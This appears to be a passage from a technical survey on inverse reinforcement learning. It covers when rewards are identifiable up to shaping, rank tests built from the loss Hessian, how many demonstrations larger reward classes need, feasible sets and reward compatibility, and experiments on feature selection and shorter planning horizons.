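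For three placements, $K \cap F$ contained only zero, so the policy determined the reward exactly. For the remaining placement, Shehab and colleagues report that $K \cap F$ consists of the constants, which contradicts their statement that the constants lie outside the feature span in all four cases.

If a nonzero constant lies in the span, then $a$ times the first distance plus $b$ times the second equals that constant in every cell. At each landmark, one distance is zero and the other is the distance between the landmarks, so $a$ and $b$ must be equal. The two distances must then have the same sum in every cell, which happens in a 5 by 5 grid only when the landmarks sit in opposite corners, where the sum is always 8. If the first placement used opposite corners, the reward is identifiable only up to a constant and the claim of exact recovery fails for that case. Otherwise recovery is exact,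 and the reward is strongly identifiable in both cases.

### A rank test that needs no demonstrations

Checking the overlap by hand is impractical for a realistic feature set. In their 2026 paper on error rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a result that reduces it to a matrix calculation. The loss in question is the usual entropy-regularised one, with linear rewards and tasks of fixed length. Its Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. They show that

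$$\mathsf{H}(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[A_j A_j^\top\right],$$

where $A_j$ is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is a feature advantage: the expected future total of that feature after the chosen action, minus its average over the actions that the policy might have taken in that state.

For a change of weights $\xi$, the curvature $\xi^\top \mathsf{H}(w)\,\xi$ is an average of squares. It is zero only if the corresponding change of reward has zero advantage at every state and action the agent can reach. The agent's choices then don't affect how much of that reward it collects in expectation, so the change is pure shaping at the states it can reach. The unidentifiable directions are therefore the kernel of the Hessian, where the curvature is zero.

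This kernel is the same at every weight vector. Whether a reward change is shaping depends on the environment and not on the current policy, and all soft-optimal policies give every action some probability, so they can reach the same states. The designer can therefore set all the weights to zero. The soft-optimal agent then picks its actions uniformly at random, and the designer can compute the feature advantages from a model of the environment alone.

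The same calculation works for the endless two-lane road. With zero weights the driver tosses a coin at every step. For each feature, take its expected discounted total after staying and subtract its total after switching:

| Starting lane | "In B" | "Switches" | "Stays in A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −1 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.9 | −1 | −0.45 |

The first two columns are independent, so Class 2 has no unidentifiable direction. Three columns with two entries each can't be independent, so Class 3 must have one. Multiplying the columns by 19, 9 and 18 and adding them gives zero in both rows, so the direction is (19, 9, 18). The hand calculation with potentials gave the same direction, even though the coin-tossing driver used here has none of the real driver's preferences.

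A rank below the number of features can also mean that one feature is a weighted sum of the others. Different weights then describe the same reward, which makes the weights harder to interpret but doesn't affect prediction. The designer can distinguish the two cases by computing the rank of the feature matrix itself.

A direction can also be nearly flat. The undiscounted progress feature from above has an advantage gap of only 0.1 in each lane, compared with 1 for "switches", so its curvature at zero weights is 100 times smaller. Unlike the kernel, the nonzero curvatures change with the weights. A designer should therefore check the Hessian's small eigenvalues as well as its zero ones, preferably at several plausible weight vectors.

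The test also requires the transition probabilities. For infinite-horizon tasks, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a version that uses them directly. It places the features and the shaping terms side by side in one matrix. If the rank of this matrix equals the sum of the separate ranks of the two parts, the policy determines the reward exactly.

### Strictly optimal demonstrators

All of this relies on a soft-optimal demonstrator. A strictly optimal one supplies only inequalities between the values of her actions. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an exact description of the rewards that remain. In the discounted setting it takes the form

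$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s') - c(s,a),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is zero for the actions she takes and any non-negative number for the actions she never takes. The shaping terms are still there, and each unused action adds an unknown penalty.

For the driver with 5,000 state-action pairs, soft-optimal behaviour leaves 1,000 potentials free. If she always takes a single action in each state, strictly optimal behaviour leaves those potentials and 4,000 penalties free, for a total of 5,000 free numbers, as many as the reward table has entries. Her behaviour rules out many possible reward tables, but it doesn't fix the reward in any direction.

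Smaller classes suffer too. Suppose the two-lane driver always stays in her lane, and the observer uses Class 2, with weight $w_1$ on being in the right lane and $w_2$ on switching. Staying in the right lane forever is worth $10w_1$, and staying in the left lane is worth nothing. Staying is optimal in both lanes exactly when

$$w_2 \le -9\,|w_1|.$$

This set is a wedge in the plane of weights. It contains both (0, −1) and (0.1, −1), the second of which describes a driver who prefers the right lane, but not enough to change lanes. With a soft-optimal driver, the same reward class yielded a single point.

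Adding a feature also has a different effect here than under soft optimality, where a new feature could add no ambiguity. If some reward in the class makes the demonstrator's actions strictly better than all others, those actions remain best under any sufficiently small change to the weights. The identified set therefore has as many dimensions as there are independent features, and each new independent feature adds one.

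Strict optimality also makes every feature span count as well-specified, because every span contains the zero reward, under which all behaviour is optimal. In Class 1, the zero reward is the only one under which always staying is optimal, so the class counts as well-specified even though it does not explain why the agent stays.

### Other regularisers and safety limits

Under the soft-optimal model, the reward is identifiable up to shaping because of how entropy treats rare actions. As an action's probability approaches zero, the slope of the entropy bonus grows without bound, so the agent never drops the action altogether. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that other regularisers (terms that reward the agent for spreading its choices) can lack this property. Without it, the reward may not be identifiable up to shaping.

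In one example, an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.88, and the observer can recover the difference of 2. If a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities replaces the bonus, the agent chooses the better action every time. It would do the same for any difference of 1 or more, so the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1. If the difference were 0.5 under this penalty, the agent would choose the better action with probability 0.75, and the observer could recover the difference exactly.

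Such a regulariser thus gives equalities for the actions that the agent uses and inequalities for those it drops. The sparse Tsallis entropy, which some imitation methods use because it produces simpler policies, has the same weakness. The general condition for avoiding it is that the regulariser's slope grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

Safety limits have a similar effect even with the entropy bonus. Suppose a driver may spend at most 2% of her time in some area, and she spends exactly that. A higher reward for the area would not change her behaviour, so her behaviour puts no upper bound on that reward.

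Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested two nested reward classes on a 36-cell grid with safety limits on two areas. The smaller class had a free reward for each of the 20 boundary cells, and the larger had one for each of the 36 cells. They gave the method the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling noise. The smaller class passed their rank test, extended to cover the safety limits, and the larger class failed it.

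Under the original limits, both classes reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour removed the limits, the difference between the learned and correct visit frequencies, summed over all state-action pairs, was about 0.0000001 for the smaller class and 0.021 for the larger one. The larger class's error is still small, since the maximum is 2. The algorithm happened to find a reward close to the true one, but the identified set also contains rewards that would send the agent into the restricted areas and keep it there.

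### Restricted classes and small errors in the dynamics

Restricting the reward class can remove unidentifiable directions, but Metelli and colleagues show that it can also make the identified set more sensitive to errors in the observer's transition probabilities. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, if the only restriction is that rewards lie between −1 and 1, a small error in the probabilities moves the set by a proportionally small amount. Their counterexamples show that this can fail under three common restrictions: rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that stay the same over time, and rewards that make every suboptimal action worse by at least some fixed margin.

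In a simplified version of the state-only case, an agent chooses between two actions, then lands in a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1. The action it picks leads to the good state with probability slightly above one half, and the other action does so with probability exactly one half. If the observer estimates the first probability as slightly below one half, only state rewards that rank the bad state at least as high as the good one can explain the choice. The nearest of these to the true reward gives both states 0, so the reward error is 1 however small the error in the probability.

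An unrestricted class avoids this jump because, unlike a state-only class, it can give the chosen action a tiny reward of its own that offsets the mistake. In the example with time-constant rewards, the sets are at least 0.25 apart. With the margin requirement, the identified set can become empty when the task is long enough.

These are single counterexamples, and Metelli and colleagues leave open which restrictions are safe in general. They also concern the position of the identified set rather than its size. Still, the state-only example doesn't depend on strict optimality. A soft-optimal agent in the same position would choose the better action slightly more than half the time, and an observer with the wrong probability would infer the right size for the reward difference between the states but the wrong sign.

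The rank test would give some warning here. The two actions have almost the same consequences, so the difference between the state rewards has an advantage close to zero, and the loss is nearly flat in that direction. The reward is identifiable in principle, but estimating it would require very accurate transition probabilities and a great many demonstrations.

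## How many more demonstrations does a larger class need?

When the number of features doubles, a learner typically needs about twice as many demonstrations to predict the demonstrator equally well. But after adding a single feature, it may need 82 times as many to recover a reward weight equally well, as an example below shows.

### Approximation error and estimation error

A learner with finitely many demonstrations can go wrong in two ways. The class may contain no reward that fits, or the demonstrations may lead the learner to a reward other than the best one in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound that separates these errors. Let $P_E$ be the distribution of whole trajectories under the demonstrator's policy, $P_\star$ the distribution under the best-in-class reward, and $\hat P$ the distribution under the learned reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

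$$D(P_E,\hat P)\;\lesssim\; D(P_E,P_\star)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,n^2}\right).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The first term on the right is the approximation error, the misfit that remains at the best-in-class reward however many demonstrations there are. The rest bounds the estimation error, the additional misfit from having only $n$ demonstrations. As before, $\lambda$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. $B$ is the maximum length of a trajectory's vector of feature totals, and $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature of the loss at the best-in-class reward. The effective dimension $d_\star$ replaces the raw number of weights, and for large $n$ it dominates the estimation error because the last fraction shrinks as $1/n^2$.

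The approximation error doesn't depend on $n$. On the two-lane road, Class 1 misfits the driver by 0.111 nats per decision. With ten decisions per trip, the approximation error is about 1.1 nats per trip, whether there are ten trips or ten million. If the classes are nested, moving to a larger one either lowers this error or leaves it unchanged.

The sign $\lesssim$ hides constant factors, including one that multiplies the approximation error. A second version of the theorem removes that factor and holds for every $n$, but its estimation error can be considerably larger when the class allows large weights.

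### What the bound assumes

The bound requires a linear reward class with bounded features and a limit on the length of the weight vector. It also requires independent trajectories, and the learner must know the transition probabilities so that it can compute soft-optimal policies for the environment. The demonstrator can follow any policy, because the bound holds under misspecification, and doesn't have to visit every state. Some earlier results on reward recovery did require visits to every state.

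The most important assumption is the curvature condition, $\kappa > 0$. It requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction of the weights, which is equivalent to every direction being identifiable. If some directions are flat, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's argument still works if the learner ignores them and computes $d_\star$ and $\kappa$ from the rest.

An unidentifiable direction therefore doesn't increase the number of demonstrations needed for prediction. Class 3 on the two-lane road has one more weight than Class 2 but produces the same policies. A learner that picks the best-fitting policy will pick the same one from either class, so it predicts equally well with both.

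A nearly flat direction is harder to deal with because the main theorem applies only once $n$ exceeds a threshold that grows at least in proportion to $1/\kappa$. A feature that makes $\kappa$ a hundred times smaller can therefore raise the threshold by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Where the effective dimension comes from

The loss for weights $w$ is the best achievable value, including the entropy bonus, minus the demonstrator's average reward, both computed under $w$. The demonstrations affect this loss only through the demonstrator's average total for each of the $d$ features, so all the estimation error comes from errors in those averages.

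Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the feature totals across trajectories and $\mathsf{H}$ the Hessian of the loss at the best-in-class weights. If the averages are off by a small vector $\Delta$, the learned weights are off by roughly $\mathsf{H}^{-1}\Delta$, and the loss rises by $\tfrac12\Delta^\top\mathsf{H}^{-1}\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ has covariance $\Sigma/n$, the expected rise is

$$\frac{d_\star}{2n},\qquad d_\star=\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma\,\mathsf{H}^{-1}\right).$$

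Dividing by $\lambda$ turns this into a divergence. This is the standard large-sample calculation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the same quantity also governs the error at finite $n$, because the curvature of this loss changes only gradually as the weights change.

In the simplest case, the class is well-specified, the starting state is fixed, and the dynamics are deterministic, so each action has only one possible outcome. Then $\Sigma=\lambda\mathsf{H}$, the effective dimension is $\lambda d$, and the expected excess divergence is $d/(2n)$. The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula.

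This result applies to the driver's polynomial classes from earlier if they are well-specified and have no unidentifiable directions. The cubic class, with 19 weights, then needs just over six times as many trajectories as the linear class, with three weights, to reach the same estimation error. A full table of 5,000 rewards would need well over a thousand times as many as the linear class.

When the model is misspecified, the effective dimension can exceed the number of weights. Suppose the only feature for the two-lane driver on her ten-decision trips counts the decisions that leave her in the right lane. The best weight is zero, so the fitted model treats her decisions as ten independent tosses of a fair coin. But she tends to stay in her lane, so her choices within a trip are correlated, and the variance of her right-lane count is about 2.4 times that of the number of heads in ten tosses.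 With $\lambda=1$, the effective dimension of this one-weight class is therefore about 2.4.

Adding the feature "switches" makes the class well-specified, which removes the approximation error. It also reduces the estimation error, because the effective dimension is then exactly 2 for a learner that maximises the likelihood of the driver's recorded choices. If the driver stayed with probability 0.9 instead of 0.731, the effective dimension would be 5.4 with one weight and 2 with two. A missing feature can therefore make a small class need more data than a larger one.

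### Why no method can do much better

Could a cleverer method escape the growth with $d$? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it can't. Take any weights $w_0$ at which the curvature condition holds, and any neighbourhood of them, however small. Once $n$ is large enough, for every method there are true weights $w_E$ in that neighbourhood for which the estimate $\hat w$ satisfies

$$(\hat w-w_E)^\top\mathsf{H}(w_E)\,(\hat w-w_E)\;\ge\; c\,\frac{\lambda d}{n}$$

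with probability at least one half. Even a learner who already knows the weights approximately can't avoid this error.

The proof reduces estimation to identifying the true weight vector among at least $8^d$ candidates around $w_0$. The candidates are close enough together that $n$ trajectories carry little information about which one is true. Identifying it takes at least $3d\log 2$ nats, but the trajectories supply at most $\tfrac14 d\log 2$, so any method picks the wrong candidate with probability at least $7/12$. A method with estimation error below the lower bound could pick the right one more often than this allows, so no such method exists.

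This lower bound matches the upper bound on the same error, up to logarithmic factors, when the class is well-specified and the dynamics are deterministic. The constant $c$ from the proof is only about 0.00015, so the result establishes how the error grows but gives little information about its size in a given problem.

### When luck looks like preference

The two bounds may not match when the dynamics are random. Suppose a driver's trips include traffic lights that turn green at random, so her average speed depends on both her choices and the lights. The learner compares this speed with the average expected under each reward, so a lucky run of green lights looks like a preference for speed. The effective dimension is then $\lambda d$ plus a term for this randomness, even in a well-specified class.

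A maximum-likelihood learner avoids the problem because it considers only how probable the demonstrator's actions were in the states that came up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that its effective dimension $d_\star$, defined so that the divergence is $d_\star/(2n)$, is exactly $d$ in a well-specified class. But its loss can have several local minima, which makes the best weights hard to find. In a two-step example with a single recorded trajectory, the loss is 1.29 at one pair of weights, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. The loss that compares feature totals is convex, so its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Nobody knows whether any method can be both computationally tractable and as accurate as the lower bound allows.

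### The price of prediction and the price of a weight

The theorem also bounds the error in the weights, but it multiplies the squared error in each direction by the curvature there. An error in a nearly flat direction adds little to the total because it hardly changes the predicted behaviour, but it matters as much as any other error of the same size if the goal is to recover the weights themselves.

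To illustrate the difference, suppose we observe 400 trajectories, each a single choice between two actions. Let $\lambda=1$ and let the true weights be zero, so the demonstrator picks each action half the time.

With one feature, whose value is 1 higher for the first action, the log-odds of choosing that action are $w_1$. Each observation provides information of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1^2=\tfrac14$ about the weight, so 400 observations provide 100, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$.

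Now add a second feature. The choices arise in two equally common situations. The first feature still differs by 1 between the actions in both, while the second differs by 1 in one situation and by 0.8 in the other. The log-odds are $w_1+w_2$ in the first situation and $w_1+0.8w_2$ in the second. The information matrix is

$$\frac{200}{4}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&0.64\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}100&90\\90&82\end{pmatrix},$$

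and its inverse, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.82&-0.90\\-0.90&1.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries, about 0.91 for the first weight and 1.0 for the second. Reducing the first weight's standard error to its original 0.1 takes $400\times 82=32{,}800$ observations.

The larger class worsens prediction far less. The expected excess divergence is $d/(2n)$, so it only doubles, from 0.00125 to 0.0025 nats per choice, and 800 observations would bring it back to 0.00125.

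The second weight is hard to estimate because the observer can learn it only by comparing the two situations. She can estimate the log-odds in each situation with a standard error of 0.14, which is good enough for prediction. But the two log-odds differ by only $0.2w_2$, so she must divide their difference by 0.2 to find $w_2$, which multiplies the difference's error by five. Most of this error then carries over to the estimate of the first weight. The reward is identifiable here, and the rank test would pass, but the smallest curvature is about 1/180 of the curvature with one feature.

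The error becomes visible when the observer uses the weights to predict choices in new situations. The true probability is 0.5 throughout:

| Feature differences | Standard error of the log-odds | Predicted probability within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), observed | 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| (1, 0.8), observed | 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| (1, 0), new | 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| (1, −1), new | 1.90 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

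These figures are for maximum likelihood. Matching feature totals can do worse, because how often each situation comes up depends partly on chance. Suppose the second action has a value of zero on both features, and the learner uses the known 50% frequency of each situation. The effective dimension is then 3 instead of 2, and the standard errors rise to about 1.28 and 1.41. Using the observed frequencies instead makes the method identical to maximum likelihood, which removes the extra error. This fix works whenever only the starting situation is random.

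If the second feature's true weight is zero, as it is here, the designer can leave the feature out and estimate the first weight with a standard error of 0.1, losing nothing. If the true weights are instead 0 and 1, the one-feature class excludes the true reward. It then has an approximation error of about 0.00103 and an estimation error of about 0.00125, for a total of 0.00228. The two-feature class has no approximation error and an estimation error of 0.0025. With 400 observations, the smaller class therefore still predicts slightly better on average, and a complexity penalty aimed at prediction could reasonably favour it.

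However, the reward estimated with only one feature is badly wrong. The first weight's true value is zero, but its estimate absorbs the effect of the missing feature and comes out near 0.90, with a standard error of 0.11. An observer reading the weights would confidently conclude that the demonstrator cares about something she ignores. With both features, the estimate of the first weight is about as far off in a typical sample, but its standard error of about 1.0 shows that it is unreliable.

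### Matching feature totals

Older guarantees aim at other targets. Abbeel and Ng's learner from 2004 has to match the demonstrator's $k$ feature totals to within a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1, so that no discounted total exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then shows that

$$n\ge\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

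demonstrations are enough to estimate every total to within $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. To keep the Euclidean distance below $\varepsilon$, each of the $k$ errors should be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. Substituting that for $\eta$ shows that the sufficient number of demonstrations grows as $k\log k$.

*A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the unknown weights as an opponent's move in a game. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so errors in the totals can change the return by at most the largest single error. Setting $\eta=\varepsilon$ is therefore enough, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only as $\log k$. With $\delta=0.05$, going from 15 features to 150 multiplies the earlier requirement by 13.6 and this one by 1.36.

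Neither guarantee limits the error in the weights. In the two-feature example, a learner could match both totals closely and still be far off on each weight. The logarithm in Syed and Schapire's bound therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound above, which concerns errors in the weights.

The rates are also hard to compare. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list Syed and Schapire's result among those whose error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, while the divergence in their own result falls as $1/n$. But a small divergence $D$ can allow a return gap of order $\sqrt D$, so a $1/n$ rate for the divergence may guarantee only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate for the return gap. They note that if the reward that matters is in the class, a learner can also control the return gap directly, without imitating the whole distribution of trajectories.

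### Estimating every reward that fits

A more demanding target is the whole identified set for a strictly optimal demonstrator, which the literature calls the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues study it for the full table, with a separate reward for every state, action and time step. They count an estimated set as accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ time steps, they prove that any method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order at least

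$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

A simple method that samples all states and actions equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors.

For each of these samples, the learner may choose any state and action, see a randomly drawn next state, and ask what the demonstrator would do there, so the samples aren't demonstrations in the usual sense. The number required grows as $S^2A$ for large $S$, so doubling the number of states quadruples it. The square arises because the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and must estimate a distribution over $S$ possible next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs. Many of the samples are therefore needed to learn about the environment, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's learner already knows.

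In a linear Markov decision process, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even with this structure, any method that reliably estimates the feasible set needs a number of observations of the demonstrator that grows at least in proportion to the number of states, $S$. This holds even if the demonstrator never randomises and the learner may ask about any state.

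For example, suppose a driver faces one of 1,000 equally likely situations and chooses once between two actions, the first with feature value 1 and the second with feature value −1. The reward is $w$ times the feature, with $w$ between −1 and 1. If she picks the first action in every situation, the feasible set contains every $w$ from 0 to 1. If she picks the second action in just one situation, only $w=0$ makes all her choices optimal. A learner who has asked about 999 situations and seen the first action in each can't tell which of these sets is right, even though the class has only one weight.

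The obstacle is the demonstrator's unknown policy. When the learner knows the policy in advance, a method from Lazzati and colleagues needs a number of exploration episodes that grows roughly as $d^2$ and doesn't depend on $S$.

### Reward compatibility

For the usual case, in which the policy is unknown, Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward fits with a question of degree. They define the non-compatibility of a reward $r$ as

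$$\overline{C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can earn under $r$, and $J^E(r)$ is the demonstrator's expected return under $r$. It is zero exactly for the rewards in the feasible set. In the example with 1,000 situations, one unexpected choice out of 1,000 raises the non-compatibility of $w=1$ from 0 to only 0.002, so a learner who misses that choice makes only a tiny error.

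Their learner estimates $J^E$ from the demonstrations and $J^*$ from its own exploration, and accepts a reward if the estimated $J^* - J^E$ is below a chosen threshold. In a linear Markov decision process, the number of demonstrations that suffices for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$, and the number of exploration episodes as $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Neither depends on the number of states. With the threshold at $\varepsilon$, the learner very probably accepts every reward in the feasible set, and any other reward it accepts has non-compatibility of at most $2\varepsilon$.

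Non-compatibility is similar to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's loss, which is the same difference but with an entropy bonus added to the best achievable return. Without the bonus, the learner can never rule out the zero reward.

A reward with small non-compatibility can also be far from the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a diner who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. Her choices show only that she likes nothing more than the muffin. A reward that values the three at 0.99, 1 and −1 is nearly correct and has a non-compatibility of 0.01. A reward that values them at 0.99, −1 and 1 has the same non-compatibility, but it reverses her preference between cake and soup.

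*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the approach to suboptimal demonstrators and to learners who can't explore. Such learners depend on a fixed batch of data, and the paper's bound for tabular problems grows as the batch's coverage of the environment gets worse. The rates it summarises are the same for optimal and suboptimal demonstrators, but they measure the samples needed to estimate transition probabilities, not how many more demonstrations a larger reward class needs.

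When features nearly coincide, non-compatibility, like prediction, can fail to reveal that a reward is far from the true one. The earlier demonstrator chooses at random in two situations. Under weights of (1, 0), her random choices lose an average of 0.5 in reward per decision. Under weights of (−0.9, 1), the two actions differ by only 0.1 in each situation, so the average loss is 0.05. The second reward is further from her true weights of zero, yet its non-compatibility is a tenth as large.

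## Do richer reward classes overfit in experiments?

Larger reward classes have done worse than smaller ones in some experiments and better in others, and few of these experiments can show whether overfitting caused the worse results. A learner overfits when it fits accidental features of its demonstrations and therefore predicts new behaviour by the same demonstrator less well. If overfitting causes a larger class's disadvantage, that disadvantage should shrink as demonstrations are added, whereas a disadvantage with another cause may not.

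### Quadratic features on three control tasks

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several feature sets on three simulated tasks. The learner swings a pendulum up and keeps it upright in Pendulum, balances a pole on a moving cart in CartPole, and swings a two-link arm above a certain height in Acrobot. For each task, they trained a program on the true reward and recorded its trajectories as demonstrations, 200 each for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot.

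The candidate features were all the state variables and all products of two state variables, including squares. With $d$ state variables, that makes $d + d(d+1)/2$ candidates. CartPole has four state variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), so it has 14 candidates. A learner that matches the expected values of all these features also matches the mean and covariance of the states the demonstrator visits.

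Baimukashev and colleagues choose among the candidate features using a behaviour model in which a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals, plus a constant. A useful feature's total should therefore correlate with log-probability. They estimate each trajectory's probability by smoothing the recorded states into a density and multiplying its values at the states along the trajectory. For each candidate, they compute an F-statistic, which measures how strongly the feature's total is linearly related to the estimated log-probability. They keep the candidates with the highest F-statistics and learn the weights by matching feature totals.

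This procedure takes little compute because it scores each feature separately, but two nearly identical features will then both score highly, and their individual weights will be hard to estimate. It also favours features that predict where the demonstrator usually is. These features help with imitation, but the demonstrator's reward may not depend on them.

The table gives the mean return of the resulting policies under the true reward, so it measures imitation, not transfer or the accuracy of the learned reward. Higher is better. The maximum on CartPole is 500, and −500 on Acrobot means the arm never reached the target height.

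| Feature set | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected candidates | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| Random subset | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The evidence is mixed. Expanding the reward class from the state variables to the full quadratic set improved the result on every task. Expanding it from the selected features to the full set made almost no difference on two tasks and made the result much worse on CartPole. The hand-picked set failed on both CartPole and Acrobot, even though Baimukashev and colleagues had refined it by trial and error. Picking a few features by hand to avoid a large feature set may therefore work worse than keeping every feature.

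Each mean comes from only 10 test runs. On Pendulum, the benchmark policy's return had a standard deviation of 88.7. If the learned policies varied as much, each mean would have a standard error of about 28, so the differences of less than 7 between the full, selected and hand-picked sets could easily be noise. The gap on CartPole is much too large to be noise between test runs. But repeated tests of a finished policy only show how its score varies with the starting position, not how much the score would vary between training runs.

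On Pendulum and Acrobot, the selected features also led to policies whose states were considerably closer to the demonstrator's than those from the full feature set, even though the returns were similar. Closeness was measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution of states into the other.

### Was the CartPole failure overfitting?

Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations between features and rewards may explain why the full set failed on CartPole, but their experiment doesn't test this. The full set can express every reward that the selected set can, so it didn't fail for lack of a suitable reward.

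Sampling noise looks too small to explain the failure. In a well-specified class with 14 weights, 200 trajectories leave an estimation error of about $14/400 = 0.035$ nats per trajectory. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ changes the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.13 here. Since scores lie between 0 and 500, the mean score can change by at most about 66 points. The full set fell 385 points short of the maximum, and estimation error alone could cause that shortfall only if the effective dimension were at least 475. A badly misspecified class can have an effective dimension well above its number of weights, but 475 would be extreme.

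An optimisation failure seems at least as likely. The estimation error formula assumes that the learner finds the best weights for its data. In the experiment, the learner updated the weights over 100 rounds, and in each round it trained a policy by trial and error instead of computing the soft-optimal one. Extra features can make this search harder even with unlimited demonstrations.

CartPole poses another problem because the task ends when the pole falls. If every step earns a negative reward, the best policy drops the pole as soon as possible. Rewards that penalise tilt are negative, and the candidate set has no constant feature to offset them, even though the true reward is a constant +1 for every step with the pole upright. A policy that pushes at random keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so the scores of 8.4 suggest that some learned rewards favoured ending the task quickly. Whether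 the learner balances the pole at all could therefore depend on including a constant feature.

Repeating the comparison with 50, 200 and 1,000 trajectories would help distinguish these explanations. Overfitting should decrease with more data, while problems caused by a bad search or a missing constant would persist.

### Shortening the planning horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the amount of data and the planning horizon, but not the set of rewards. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. They found that a learner often imitates the demonstrator better when it assumes a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's own. They argue that this is because a shorter horizon allows fewer different policies, so the learner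 has less room to overfit.

Their argument rests on a bound. Suppose the learner sees $N$ state-action pairs from a demonstrator with discount factor $\gamma_0$, and learns with a smaller factor $\gamma$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, there are $|S|$ states, and $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward at $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value lost by following the learned policy is at most

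$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

The square-root term is the loss from estimating the reward with limited data. It grows with $\gamma$ because reward errors accumulate over more steps when the horizon is longer and, according to Xu and colleagues, because $\Pi_\gamma$ gets larger. The other term is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate $\gamma$ may therefore be best.

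The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the horizons $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $h_0 = 1/(1-\gamma_0)$. If $c$ stands for the square root, the bound becomes

$$R_{\max}\left(2ch^2 + h_0 - h\right).$$

Each extra step of horizon reduces the planning loss by a fixed amount but increases the estimation loss by a growing amount. If $c$ didn't depend on the horizon, the best horizon would be $h = 1/(4c)$. More data reduces $c$, which lengthens the best horizon.

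The bound shows how a shorter horizon could help, but gives little indication of how much. With 100 states, 100 observations, $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $c$ is about 0.195 if $\Pi_\gamma$ contains a single policy, which makes the bound as tight as possible. The bound at the best horizon is then $99.4\,R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $100\,R_{\max}$.

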